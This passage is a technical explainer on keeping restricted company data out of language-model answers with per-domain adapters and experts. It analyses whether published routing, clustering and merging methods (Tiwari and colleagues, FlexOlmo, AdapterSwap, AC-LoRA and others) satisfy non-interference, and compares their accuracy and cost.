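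Felix could use the fraud rules through retrieval, but no model would have trained on them. If his team needs code suggestions that reflect those rules and appear as quickly as he types, the company must train a model for that team too, repeating the training on common documents that it has already done for every other model.

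## One expert per domain: training, choosing and combining

Tiwari and colleagues avoid this repetition by training only once on each domain, which produces a separate small set of parameters called an expert. When a user asks a question, software chooses a few relevant experts from the domains she may read and combines them to produce one answer. The example company would need four rounds of training instead of eleven, and the same four experts would also work for any new policy.

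Restricted data could enter such a system when the company trains the experts, when the software chooses among them (gating) or when it combines them (aggregation). All three steps have to satisfy the definition.

### Training an expert

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes text through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which combines information from a token and those before it, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. Tiwari and colleagues start from a model pre-trained only on public data, freeze it, and insert an adapter before the feedforward network in every block. Training on domain dⱼ then changes only the adapter eⱼ.

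They also tried larger experts, from the feedforward networks alone up to a full copy of the model. On the largest Reddit forums, every option lowered perplexity by 30% to 70%, depending on the forum, and they reported that full copies beat adapters by no more than 0.1%. Each full copy of this small GPT-2 has 117 million parameters and each adapter has 14.1 million, so fifty copies would need almost 5.9 billion parameters, compared with 705 million for fifty adapters.

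This step satisfies the definition because eⱼ depends only on dⱼ, the public model and the random choices in training.

An expert's starting point also affects who may safely use it. In the earlier modular language model of *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), a new expert starts as a copy of the existing expert closest to it in subject. As with whole models, copying is safe only if everyone who may read the new domain may also read the old one. Tiwari and colleagues avoid this restriction by starting every expert from the public model.

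### Why an ordinary mixture of experts fails

Mixture-of-experts models also contain parts called experts, but their purpose is to save computation. Each block has several feedforward networks, and a gate, also called a router, picks a few of them for each token. If r(x) is the list of scores that the gate gives the experts for token x, and Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the block computes

y = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ × Mᵢ(x)

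The sum runs over the k experts with the highest scores, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) explain in *FlexOlmo* that developers usually train the gate and all the experts together on the full dataset. A batch of fraud rules goes to whichever experts the gate picks, so no expert belongs to a single domain.

Even when each expert is trained on only one domain, a gate trained on all the data can let restricted data affect an answer. Suppose the gate gives the payments expert and the transaction-format expert a score of 1 each on Priya's question, so each gets a weight of 50%. The fraud rules often mention the transaction format, and training the gate on them raises the transaction-format expert's score to 2. The weights become 27% for payments and 73% for transaction format. Priya's answer has now changed because of the fraud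 rules, even though the fraud expert is switched off for her. Tiwari and colleagues therefore rule out any gate learned from the entire training set.

Layers outside the experts can leak as well. In DEMix, each document's known domain determines which expert trains on it, so there is no learned gate. But the attention layers and the input embeddings train on all domains. Gururangan and colleagues removed one expert at a time and measured perplexity on the text of the missing domain. They compared the result with a model retrained without that domain:

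| Model | Average perplexity on the domain in question |
|---|---|
| All experts active | 18.2 |
| That domain's expert removed | 28.5 |
| Retrained without the domain | 30.6 |

In six of eight domains, the model with the domain's expert removed still predicted that domain's text better than a model trained without that text. The comparison isn't exact, because the retrained model learned from old books in place of the missing domain. Still, the most likely explanation is that the shared layers retained some information about the removed domain, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert doesn't guarantee forgetting. Tiwari and colleagues leave everything outside the experts unchanged after public pre-training.

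### Choosing the experts

The most direct way to choose experts is to run every permitted one on the start of the user's text and keep those that predict it best. Tiwari and colleagues consider this too slow and propose three faster methods.

#### With a known domain

Sometimes a request can include a label for the domain its text resembles. If Priya is editing a file in the payments repository, for example, her editor can send the label "payments". Before the service starts, the company measures each expert's perplexity on a little held-out text from every domain and stores the results in a table. When a request arrives, the software looks up the row for its label, removes the experts that the user's policy doesn't allow, and picks the k remaining experts with the lowest perplexity.

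Suppose held-out payments code has a perplexity of 30 under e₁, 12 under e₂, 18 under e₃ and 15 under e₄. Priya may not use e₄, so the software removes it before picking the best two experts (k = 2), and she gets e₂ and e₃. If the software picked the best two first and then removed e₄, she would be left with e₂ alone. With different fraud rules, e₄ might have done worse on payments code, and she would have had e₂ and e₃. The fraud rules would therefore affect which experts she gets, which is the same mistake as filtering search results too late.

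The method satisfies the definition if its steps are done in the correct order. Each number in the table depends on one expert and one domain's held-out text, and Priya's ranking uses a number only if she has access to both. The number of measurements grows with the square of the number of domains. Fifty domains need 2,500 measurements and 10,000 would need 100 million, although the company could skip pairs of domains that no single user may read.

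#### By similarity

If a query has no label, the software has to infer its subject from the text. Tiwari and colleagues use BERT, a public model that turns text into a vector of 768 numbers. They compute a vector for each domain in advance by averaging over its training text. When a query arrives, they compute a vector for its first c tokens and use cosine similarity to compare it with the vector of every domain the user may read. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

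To favour larger domains, they adjust the similarity φₙ of domain n for size:

φₙ′ = φₙ + λSₙ

Sₙ is the domain's share of the training examples and must be calculated only from examples the user may read. λ sets how much this share adds to the score. Suppose a user may read two domains, one with 1,000 examples and a similarity of 0.80, and the other with 3,000 examples and a similarity of 0.70. With λ = 0.4, their scores are 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.90 and 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.00, so the larger domain ranks first.

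If the company computed the shares over its whole collection, including 16,000 restricted examples, the shares would be 5% and 15%. The scores would then be 0.82 and 0.76, and the smaller domain would rank first, so the amount of restricted data would have changed the choice. The published formula avoids this leak by using only accessible examples.

The experiments used λ = 0.4 by default, which gives size a lot of influence. If a domain's share of the readable data is ten percentage points larger, its score rises by 0.04, about as much as if its vector went from 16° away from the query to perfectly aligned with it. A small, highly relevant repository can therefore easily score lower than a large, loosely related one. As with other tuning, a company should adjust λ or k on public data or separately for each policy.

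A trained gate can also pass if each part of it learns from only one domain. Shi and colleagues give each expert its own row of numbers in the gate. They start the row as the average embedding of some of the domain's documents, then train it on that domain alongside a frozen row for the public model. Deleting the fraud row therefore leaves Priya's rows unchanged.

They also offer an optional tuning step that breaks non-interference. For each closed dataset, they train a classifier to find public texts that resemble it, and then tune all the rows together on those texts. The texts are public, but their selection depends on closed data, so every row then depends on every closed dataset. With eight experts, skipping the step lowered the average benchmark score only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

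#### By cluster

Comparing a query with every permitted domain takes longer as the number of domains grows. The third method first groups similar domains, then searches only the most promising group:

1. In advance, compute a vector for each domain and sort all m domains into s clusters.
2. When a query arrives, compute the centre of each cluster from the domains in it that the user may read.
3. Choose the cluster whose centre is most similar to the query, ignoring clusters in which the user may read nothing.
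4. Within that cluster, pick the k readable domains with the highest adjusted scores.

Tiwari and colleagues recompute the cluster centres for each policy so that restricted domains can't affect which cluster is chosen. But they form the clusters in step 1 from all domains, including those the user may not read.

### Restricted data can change the clusters

The following counterexample is original analysis, not from Tiwari and colleagues. In it, Priya's three domains are A, B and C, and the fraud rules are R. Their vectors lie in a plane, with A at 0°, B at 4°, C at 10° and R at 20°. All four domains have the same amount of data, so size makes no difference. The company uses two clusters and picks two experts for each query. Priya's query is at 5.5°.

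A common way to form clusters is to minimise the sum of the squared distances between each member and the centre of its cluster. Grouping A, B and C and leaving R alone gives a sum of about 50.7. Pairing A with B and C with R gives 58, and the other divisions give larger sums still, so the clusters are {A, B, C} and {R}. Priya isn't allowed to read R, so the software searches the first cluster. B is 1.5° from her query, C is 4.5° away and A is 5.5° away, so she gets the two closest, B and C.

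If Felix rewrites the fraud rules and R moves to 11°, grouping A, B and C together still gives 50.7, but grouping them as {A, B} and {C, R} now gives only 8.5. Priya may read only C in {C, R}, so that cluster's centre for her is 10°. The centre of {A, B} is 2°. Her query is 3.5° from the {A, B} centre and 4.5° from C, so the software searches {A, B} and picks both A and B.

| Position of R | Clusters | Centres for Priya | Experts chosen |
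|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | {A, B, C} and {R} | 4.7° | B and C |
| 11° | {A, B} and {C, R} | 2° and 10° | A and B |

Priya's query and the data she may read are the same in both rows. If A, B and C assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to the same next token, and the chosen experts are weighted equally, the token's combined probability is 0.65 in the first row and 0.35 in the second. The cluster method therefore violates non-interference.

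The result doesn't depend on this clustering rule. Average-linkage clustering, which repeatedly joins the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members, gives the same clusters in both cases.

In practice the leak is small. No fraud rule reaches Priya, and she could learn at most roughly which of her domains the restricted text resembles. But Felix could deliberately change R to send her a signal each time the company recomputes the clusters, and the definition also excludes that.

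Tiwari and colleagues state that the similarity and cluster methods are both "carefully designed to ensure non-interference". The version they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024 has the same clustering step as the preprint. Its pseudocode passes the vectors of all m domains to the clustering function. According to the accompanying text, the clusters are allocated offline and only their centres are computed for each query. They also print a tree diagram that puts each forum in one cluster, regardless of the user's policy. The claim of non-interference is therefore wrong for the cluster method as published, but the counterexample doesn't affect the other two methods. An implementation may differ from the pseudocode, so a reviewer should check the code.

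#### Three repairs

A company can form the clusters separately for each policy, using only the domains that policy includes. In the example, A, B and C would always form {A, B} and {C}, wherever R is, and Priya would always get A and B. The company can store the clusters for each policy in use and recompute them when one of that policy's domains changes.

It can also define the clusters from public text alone, by fixing s centres using a public corpus and assigning each domain to the nearest one. The position of C then depends on C and the public text, not on R, and one set of centres serves every user. But if a company's documents are mostly about payments, nearly all of its domains may fall in one cluster, and clustering would then make the search no faster.

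The simplest fix is to compare the query with each permitted domain directly. Tiwari and colleagues measured 0.16 seconds for 10,000 domains and consider the method fast enough for tens of thousands. With a million domains it took 17 seconds, while a search through 1,000 clusters took about 0.15 seconds, but few companies have anywhere near a million reader lists. The direct comparison also chose better experts, with an average difference of 3% on the Reddit data and 9% on Python code.

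### Combining the chosen experts

#### Weighted outputs

The software can run every chosen expert on the same text and average their probabilities for the next token. Tiwari and colleagues take the weights from the method that Gururangan and colleagues introduced for DEMix. An expert counts for more if it gave a higher probability to the text so far. Let Lⱼ be the probability that expert j gave to that text. If all chosen experts are equally likely to fit before any text arrives, Bayes' rule gives expert j the weight

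wⱼ = Lⱼ / (L₁ + … + Lₖ)

Suppose Priya's software has chosen two experts, and the text so far has a likelihood of 0.02 under the first and 0.01 under the second. The weights are 0.02/0.03 = 2/3 and 0.01/0.03 = 1/3. If the first expert gives the next token a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.3, the combined probability is

2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.5

If that token then appears, the likelihoods become 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 and 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, so the next weights are 80% and 20%. Small advantages accumulate over a longer text. If two experts start with equal weights and one gives each token a probability 10% higher than the other does, its weight will be above 99% after fifty tokens, and the combination will be almost identical to that expert from then on.

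The calculation uses only the user's text and the chosen experts, so it satisfies the definition if the choice of experts does. The denominator must include only those experts. If it also included a restricted expert, the chosen experts' weights would add up to less than 1, and the shortfall would reveal how well the restricted domain fits Priya's text.

Starting with equal weights lowers accuracy somewhat. Gururangan and colleagues tested several starting weights on subjects that none of their experts had trained on. For their largest model, the average perplexity was 18.7 with equal starting weights and 17.1 with weights carried over from earlier text. A plain average of all eight experts gave 20.1.

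A company that carries the weights over must keep a separate set for each user and compute it only from the experts that user is permitted to use. If Priya and Felix shared running weights, his questions about fraud could change her answers.

#### Merged parameters

Running several experts takes several times as much computation as running one. The alternative is to average the parameters of the chosen adapters, weighted by their gating scores, and run the merged adapter once. This also satisfies the definition if the choice of experts and their scores depend only on permitted domains.

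Merging the experts' parameters takes less computation than combining their outputs, but it is less accurate. On the Reddit data, combining outputs lowered perplexity by up to 38%, while merging parameters lowered it by 29%. A network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters doesn't give the same result as averaging the outputs.

Newer experiments point the same way. Shi and colleagues trained three specialised models from a public model with 7 billion parameters and combined all four in different ways:

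| Method | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Parameters merged equally | 39.6 |
| Parameters merged by fit to the input | 42.2 |
| Outputs combined by fit to the input | 43.4 |

More elaborate merging may not help. *PermDoRA* (2026) tested merging methods that account for the geometry of the adapters' parameters, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found no consistent improvement over simple merging across several domains.

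On mathematics problems in the same benchmark, the mathematics model scored 50.4 alone, but combining the models' outputs lowered the score to 21.2. The weights came from a softmax over log-likelihoods, which is the same formula as the Bayesian rule with equal starting weights. The score may have dropped because the weights measure how well a model predicts the wording of a question, and the model that does this best may be poor at answering it. Tiwari and colleagues measured only perplexity, which wouldn't show a loss of this kind.

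### Results on GPT-2 and OPT

Tiwari and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 and 2024 on two models that were already old. They tested GPT-2 on the 50 Reddit forums and OPT, an open model that Meta released in 2022, on 79 public code repositories in five programming languages. They drew 790 random policies for the repositories, in addition to the 500 for the forums, and both sets cover every possible number of accessible domains. The software chose three experts by default.

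They compared the experts with the public model and with a single model fine-tuned on all domains. The reductions below are relative to the public model's perplexity, for a user with access to all domains:

| Experiment | Separate experts | One model trained on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, outputs combined | About 38% | 48% |
| Reddit, parameters merged | 29% | 48% |
| Code, outputs combined | 44% to 62%, depending on the language | About 75% |

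This user may read everything, so she could safely use the single model, and the gap between the columns shows how much keeping the domains separate raises perplexity. The increase is larger than it looks, because the percentages are relative to the public model. On Reddit, perplexity is 62% of the public model's with separate experts and 52% with the single model, so the experts' perplexity is about 19% higher. On code, theTable's figures are between 38% and 56% for the experts and about 25% for the single model, so the experts' perplexity is roughly 1.5 to 2.2 times as high.

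With only one accessible forum, perplexity fell by 11.5% on average. The benefit is smaller mostly because a randomly chosen forum usually has little to do with the text. To check this, Tiwari and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each of 50 policies and also found that the improvement shrank as fewer domains were accessible.

Companies rarely assign access at random. Priya spends most of her time on payments code, which she is allowed to read, so her experience may be closer to the favourable cases than to the average. Someone whose work often borders on material she isn't allowed to read would benefit less.

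#### How many experts to use

Combining more experts doesn't always improve results. When all 50 forums were accessible, giving every expert the same weight worked worst. Weighting all 50 by relevance did better, and using only the top few did best.

The best number of experts to combine depends on which domains the user may access. If the user has access to only a few, combining several experts helps because none is likely to match the text. If the user has access to many, including the text's own domain, one good expert can be enough. If the user can't access the text's domain, or the software has to guess which domain that is, two to four experts work best.

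The published algorithm always chooses from the domain experts, even when none of them is relevant. Shi and colleagues include the public model among their experts, and a company could do the same here. The public model is open to everyone, so adding it is safe as long as its score doesn't depend on restricted data.

#### When the most relevant domain is closed

Tiwari and colleagues also tested what happens when a user can't access the domain a text comes from. Priya would be in this position if she wrote fraud-detection code without access to the fraud repository. When the user had access to only a few domains, losing the most relevant one made a large difference.

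Access to the text's own domain mattered much less when many domains were accessible. The best improvement was about 40% on Reddit and 63% on Python code when the text's own domain could be among them, and only 8% and 4% lower when it wasn't. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a large number of less relevant experts can almost make up for the missing one.

This conclusion is weaker for code than it looks, because many of the repositories seem to be copies of one another. The diagram of the 79 repositories lists seven called cdnjs under different owners, five called material-ui and three called azure-sdk-for-python. When the software excluded one copy of the Azure repository, another was often still available. The small loss on Python may therefore show only that a near-duplicate can replace the original. Tiwari and colleagues don't report a test with the duplicates removed.

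Some of the Reddit forums also overlap in subject, such as those for basketball and the NBA. But two forums on the same sport contain different conversations, so this result is better evidence that related material can help. It is only weak evidence about restricted facts, because if the €9,000 threshold appears only in the fraud rules, the other experts can't supply it, and a secure system must not give it to Priya.

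### Speed and memory

Running three experts one after another would take about three times as long as running one, so Tiwari and colleagues ran them in parallel on three GPUs. With 10,000 domains and GPT-2 Large, the added delay was at most 1.9%, and each GPU needed at most 13% more memory than one running the ordinary model.

These figures measure delay but not total memory use or computation. For the longest task, the three GPUs together used about 10.9 gigabytes of memory, 3.4 times the 3.2 gigabytes used by a single model. They also did roughly three times the computation. Tiwari and colleagues list this as a limitation and hope that better parameter merging will remove it.

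The initial delay is also hard to see in the averages, because Tiwari and colleagues averaged over 1,000 generated tokens. Before the first suggestion, the software must turn the sample text into a vector, which takes about 0.008 seconds, and compare it with the domains, which takes 0.16 seconds for 10,000 of them. Generating one token takes about 0.17 seconds, so by these timings the first token would take twice as long as usual. With 1,000 domains, the comparison takes only about 0.02 seconds, so most companies would barely notice the delay.

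A bigger problem is that the accuracy and speed results come from different settings. By default, the software examined the first 10,000 tokens of a text before choosing experts in the accuracy tests, but only 100 in the speed tests. Some forums took thousands of tokens to identify, so a choice based on 100 will be less reliable, and Tiwari and colleagues don't report perplexity for the full system at the faster setting. A coding assistant rarely has 10,000 tokens before its first suggestion. The known-domain method avoids this problem because it needs only the repository's name, and it was also the most accurate of the three.

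Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with users who frequently change subject. The software chooses new experts only after a fixed number of tokens, 200 in the speed tests and 500,000 by default in the accuracy tests. If Priya switches from payments code to build scripts in the meantime, she keeps the old experts and gets worse suggestions. Choosing more often would help, and the software can do this while it generates text. But to follow a change of subject, it would have to choose from shorter samples, which make similar domains harder to tell apart.

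## Adapter systems for larger models

Tiwari and colleagues tested their experts on small, old models. Other groups have since built similar systems on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly with LoRA adapters as the experts. A reviewer can ask the same three questions about each system: what data each part was trained on, what data affects how the system chooses parts, and what data affects how it combines them.

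### A retriever fitted on every domain

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) divides an organisation's data by access category, splits large categories further to shorten training, and trains one LoRA adapter on each partition. The paper tests this design on four base models of about 7 billion parameters: Falcon, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. Pages from 21 websites, such as booking.com and npr.org, stand in for restricted domains.

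Each adapter learns from a single partition while the base model stays frozen, so the training satisfies non-interference. All the adapters start from the same random values, which turned out to be critical for mixing them later. Sharing these values is safe because they don't depend on any data.

The choice of adapters is less clean. It works in four steps:

1. SBERT, a public model, turns sample texts from every partition into vectors of 768 numbers.
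2. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) shortens the vectors, keeping the directions that best separate the partitions.
3. A Gaussian mixture model describes the shortened vectors as a set of clouds, one per adapter.
4. For each query, the software ranks the adapters by how dense their clouds are at the query's position, and excludes those the user may not use.

The exclusion comes only in step 4, after restricted texts have influenced steps 2 and 3. A small example, not from the paper, shows that this influence can change a user's answer. Suppose each text is a point with two coordinates and LDA keeps one of them. If the texts within each domain scatter equally in both directions, LDA keeps the coordinate in which the domains' centres differ most. The payments code is centred at (0, 0) and the transaction format at (2, 2), and Priya's question is at (0.5, 1.5).

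| Centre of the fraud rules | Spread of the three centres | Coordinate kept | Adapter closest to Priya's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 8 horizontally, 2.7 vertically | Horizontal | Payments |
| (0, 4) | 2.7 horizontally, 8 vertically | Vertical | Transaction format |

The spread is the sum of squared distances from the average. In the first row, Priya's question is 0.5 from the payments code and 1.5 from the transaction format, and in the second row these distances are swapped. She gets a different adapter because Felix rewrote rules she isn't allowed to read. AdapterSwap therefore fails the strict definition for the same reason the published cluster method does, and the leak is similarly narrow.

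A company could make the retriever compliant by learning the directions from public text and fitting each domain's cloud separately. It is uncertain how much accuracy this would lose. The top-ranked adapter was the right one for 69% to 81% of the texts with linear discriminant analysis, and for 45% to 53% with principal components analysis, which ignores the partition labels. But the second version also used texts from every partition, so it doesn't show how well a compliant retriever would do.

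Fleshman and colleagues then apply the top adapter, or average the top two or three. To measure the results, they gave the model the first half of a page and calculated its perplexity on the second half:

| Base model | Right adapter | Top-ranked adapter | Average of top two | Right adapter closed to the user | Page deleted, adapter retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 2.9 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 16.1 | 13.4 |
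| Gemma | 1.7 | 3.1 | 588 | 68.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

The very low figures mostly reflect memorisation, since each adapter was trained on its pages ten times. When a page is left out of training, its perplexity rises to between 12 and 26 (last column), even with an adapter trained on the rest of the same website. Someone writing a new document should expect results closer to those in the last column.

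Surprisingly, in three of the four models, averaging the top two adapters gave worse results than denying the user access to the right adapter, even though the top two included the right one at least 82% of the time.

With this design, the organisation can delete a document by retraining one adapter, which takes as little as one eightieth of the time needed to fine-tune on all the data. It should also refit the retriever if the document was among the samples used to fit it.

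### Choosing and weighting by similarity

Huawei's *AC-LoRA*, which Lazier, Dhar and two colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, trains a separate adapter on each sensitive dataset and uses a base model trained only on public data. The system stores embeddings of each adapter's training documents. When a user asks a question, it compares the question with the documents she may read, picks the adapters whose documents are most similar, and weights them by similarity. It needs no trained retriever or gate to do this.

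In a model without adapters, a weight matrix W turns an input x into Wx. Adapter j adds BⱼAⱼx, where Aⱼ and Bⱼ are its two thin matrices. If gⱼ is the weight from the similarity scores, the combined layer computes

output = Wx + Σ gⱼ × BⱼAⱼx

The sum runs over the chosen adapters. Each term comes from one permitted domain, and each weight is computed from the question and permitted documents. This satisfies the definition as long as the software excludes restricted documents before it ranks anything or scales the weights.

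Huawei tested the system on RepLiQA, a question-answering dataset, and on FlanV2, a collection of language tasks. Another language model graded the RepLiQA answers. A version for images combines adapters for Stable Diffusion. *AC-LoRA* claims state-of-the-art results and a "strong information isolation guarantee".

One feature conflicts with a strict reading of that guarantee. If the most relevant adapter is closed to the user, the system displays a hint that the most relevant information may not be accessible. The system has to compare her question with restricted documents to produce this hint, so what she sees depends on those documents. As with refusals that depend on restricted text, Priya could vary her questions, note which ones trigger the hint, and gradually work out what the fraud rules discuss.

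Many companies would accept this, since employees need to know whom to ask for access. But it is declassification, so the company should decide on it deliberately. A safer hint could use a public catalogue with a one-line description of each domain. Priya would learn that a fraud domain exists, but the hint would not depend on what Felix wrote in that domain.

The stored embeddings also need protection. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) keeps only one vector per adapter, which summarizes how the adapter responds to sample text, but warns that even these vectors may preserve information about the samples. A company should give each vector the same label as the documents it was derived from.

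#### Scoring adapters without their documents

A system can also choose adapters without storing anything about their documents. *SEQR* (2025) rules out training a router across protected datasets, because attackers may be able to extract information about the data from the router. Instead, it picks the adapter whose output BⱼAⱼx has the largest norm for the input x.

To make this fast, all the adapters share one matrix A, frozen at its random starting values. The software computes Ax once. It can also split each Bⱼ in advance into QⱼRⱼ, where Rⱼ is small and multiplying by Qⱼ doesn't change a vector's length. Then

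length of BⱼAx = length of RⱼAx

For a LoRA of rank 64 in a layer 4,096 numbers wide, Rⱼ has 4,096 entries and Bⱼ has 262,144. The score of adapter j depends only on the question, the public model, the random matrix and domain j, so ranking the permitted adapters by score satisfies the definition.

But an adapter can respond strongly without being relevant. In its experiments, *LoRAWeaver* found that the direction of an adapter's response was a better guide to relevance than the strength of the response. *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG)* (2025) also selects adapters without additional training or data, choosing again for every token and layer.

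### Users with several domains

Jayaraman and colleagues, most of them at Oracle, don't select adapters by relevance at all. A user's permissions alone determine which adapters answer, so no document can influence the choice. They compare three ways to serve someone with access to several domains:

- Activate trains one adapter per domain, runs all the permitted ones and averages their outputs inside the model.
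- Merge trains the same adapters, then combines their parameters in advance for each set of domains that some user may read.
- Union trains a new adapter on the pooled data of each such set.

Union follows the design with one model per policy, but uses adapters instead of full models. All three systems use only permitted data to train and combine their parts, so they satisfy strict non-interference if their tuning also satisfies it. The tuning in the experiments didn't quite do so, because the researchers searched for one set of training settings that worked best overall.

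They prove a slightly different property, that all three mechanisms give only "relevant" responses. A response is relevant if the model generates it with parameters trained on the user's domains, plus any parameters that belong to no domain. This definition covers the parameters that produce the answer but not the data that led to their selection, so AdapterSwap could meet it even though restricted texts influence its retriever.

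The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five public datasets with between three and ten domains. For questions from a user's own domains, Jayaraman and colleagues compared the permitted adapters with adapters for other domains. The table gives the difference in how often Llama produced exactly the reference answer, in percentage points, for users with two domains:

| Dataset | Domains | Activate | Merge | Union |
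|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 3 | 27 | 21 | 34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3 | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 20 | 18 | 59 |
| RCV1 (news stories) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 24 |

A larger difference means that more of what the adapters learned survives when the system combines them. Union is well ahead on most datasets. Activate's quality collapses with more than two domains and Merge's declines more slowly, while Union still does well with more than four. On the fifth dataset, PubMedQA, the differences are close to zero for every mechanism because the researchers made its ten domains by dividing similar medical questions into clusters.

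The exact figures are uncertain because Jayaraman and colleagues trained each setting only once and the GPQA test set has just 88 questions. They also say their approach doesn't support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps or scale beyond a handful of domains, which matters for a company with hundreds of reader lists.

Adapters that look separate can still depend on each other's data because of how they are trained. *PermDoRA* trains each domain's adapter with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a penalty that normally discourages changes to parameters that were important for earlier data. If the earlier data is public, the penalty is harmless, but if it comes from another domain, the adapter depends on that domain too. A reviewer should check which data was used to compute the penalty.

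### Experts that data owners can withdraw

FlexOlmo, by Shi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, lets organisations contribute to one model without handing over their data. Each organisation trains an expert privately and shares only the expert's weights. The operator can later leave that expert out for particular users, or for everyone if the organisation withdraws.

The public model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Seven other datasets stood in for closed data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens. The combined model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters. It runs four experts for each token, using 20 billion parameters.

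An expert here is a full set of feedforward networks, not a small adapter. During training, the owner places it next to a frozen copy of the public expert, and the model learns to use the two together. Because every owner trains alongside the same public expert, the new experts also work better with one another. No owner needs anyone else's closed data, so each expert depends only on public data and its owner's collection.

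In a test with four experts, this training raised FlexOlmo's average benchmark score from 38.8 to 46.7. Weighted outputs, the best of the earlier methods, scored 43.4. FlexOlmo also avoided their collapse on mathematics, where it scored 51.5. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 with twice as much training computation as FlexOlmo. With the same amount, it averaged 46.3, slightly below FlexOlmo.

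#### Does the router meet the strict definition?

The basic router, whose rows are trained separately, can meet the non-interference requirement if the software deletes the rows of restricted experts before it picks the top four experts and computes their weights.

Each row also comes with a negative number that lowers the expert's score. Shi and colleagues added it because each expert competes only with the public expert during training, but with all the others afterwards. If the developers set these numbers by testing the assembled model, the numbers depend on every closed dataset. Removing them lowered the model's average score only from 46.7 to 45.8, so a company that can't set them safely could leave them out.

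Shi and colleagues require that removing an expert completely removes its data. The optional joint tuning, which breaks non-interference, also weakens this guarantee. If a newspaper withdraws after the tuning, the other rows still reflect public texts chosen for their resemblance to its articles. The operator would have to go back to the untuned rows or repeat the tuning without the newspaper, and the tuning took 5 billion tokens in the experiments.

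When the researchers removed the news expert, news writing got worse and performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. This is the expected result if the separation works, but the test would not detect a small trace of the news data in the router.

Owners also have to trust whoever holds the weights. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each, and tried ten times to generate a close match to the document. They succeeded for 1.6% with the mathematics model alone and 0.7% with FlexOlmo, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on the documents. They recommend that owners of private or sensitive data train their expert with differential privacy before sharing it.

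### Access control at IBM's gateway

Engineers have also implemented the basic design. *Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes secure-inference, an open-source IBM project that works with llm-d, a system for running language models on many servers. The company trains one LoRA adapter per domain, such as finance or engineering. A gateway in front of the model checks the user's identity, then queries a separate policy engine about the user's role, department and clearance. The gateway selects an adapter by comparing the adapter's subject with the question.

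Venkatesh and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who asks for database code. The gateway confirms that he may use the engineering adapter, finds a similarity of 0.91 and sends his question to a server with that adapter loaded. A contractor who asks the same question gets general advice from the base model. They write that unauthorised users can't reach restricted adapters "under any circumstances". This is IBM's own description, and it includes no measurements of accuracy, speed or leakage.

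Using one adapter per request avoids the problems of merging, but the gateway must still exclude adapters the user can't access before it looks for the best match. Otherwise, a contractor with access to a product adapter could get either that adapter or the base model, depending on the restricted engineering data. A buyer should test this with a user who has access to some adapters but not the one that best matches the request.

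Separate adapters also can't vary the level of detail within a domain. Venkatesh and colleagues want a partner who asks about the product roadmap to get the headline dates, and an executive who asks to get the full plan. With one adapter per domain, the company would have to put the headline dates in a separate domain.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) instead uses one adapter per access policy. One adapter reveals everything, another masks personal data, and a third reveals information under a set level of differential privacy. A token in the request determines which adapter is used. This design is more flexible, but it provides controlled release of information rather than non-interference, because a masked answer about a restricted record still depends on that record.

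### How the costs grow

If each domain has one adapter, storage grows in proportion to the number of domains. Fleshman and colleagues say an adapter has less than 0.1% as many parameters as the base model, but the settings they list for the website experiment imply about 160 million parameters per adapter for Llama 2, or over 2%. At two bytes per parameter, that is 0.32 gigabytes per adapter and 16 gigabytes for 50 domains. A FlexOlmo expert has roughly 4.25 billion parameters, so 50 of them would take about 425 gigabytes.

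With Union, storage depends on the number of different policies. Ten domains allow 1,023 non-empty combinations. Storing an adapter for each would take 327 gigabytes at the same adapter size, and training them all would be a bigger problem than storing them.

The company also has to decide which adapters to keep in memory. Huawei offers the option of loading all adapters in advance, which takes more memory, or loading them on demand, which makes answers slower. A disk that reads 3 gigabytes per second loads a 0.32-gigabyte adapter in about a tenth of a second and a FlexOlmo expert in almost three seconds. Running several experts also adds computation. A version of FlexOlmo with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much computation per token as an ordinary model of the same base size.

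The quality lost in merging is harder to fix by spending more. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) trained a separate adapter on each document and merged the five most relevant ones for each question, using the open model Qwen3-8B. Plain averaging and three more elaborate methods scored within about one point of one another on every dataset. The paper attributes the loss to combining independently trained adapters at all, rather than to the formula for combining them. Jayaraman and colleagues found one merging method better and more stable than others, but its quality still fell as they added domains.

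FlexOlmo's results suggest changing the training instead, so that each expert learns alongside a shared public expert. This requires no restricted data from other domains, so it is compatible with non-interference. Shi and colleagues didn't test this method on LoRA adapters, and doing so would be useful for a company that can't store full experts.

#### Facts split between domains

Some facts can be inferred only by combining information from more than one domain. Suppose the payments code sends refund requests through queue 7, and the transaction format specifies that messages in queue 7 expire after 30 minutes. Priya, who may read both, asks how long a refund request lasts. The payments adapter was trained without the time limit, and the transaction-format adapter was trained without the fact that refunds use this queue.

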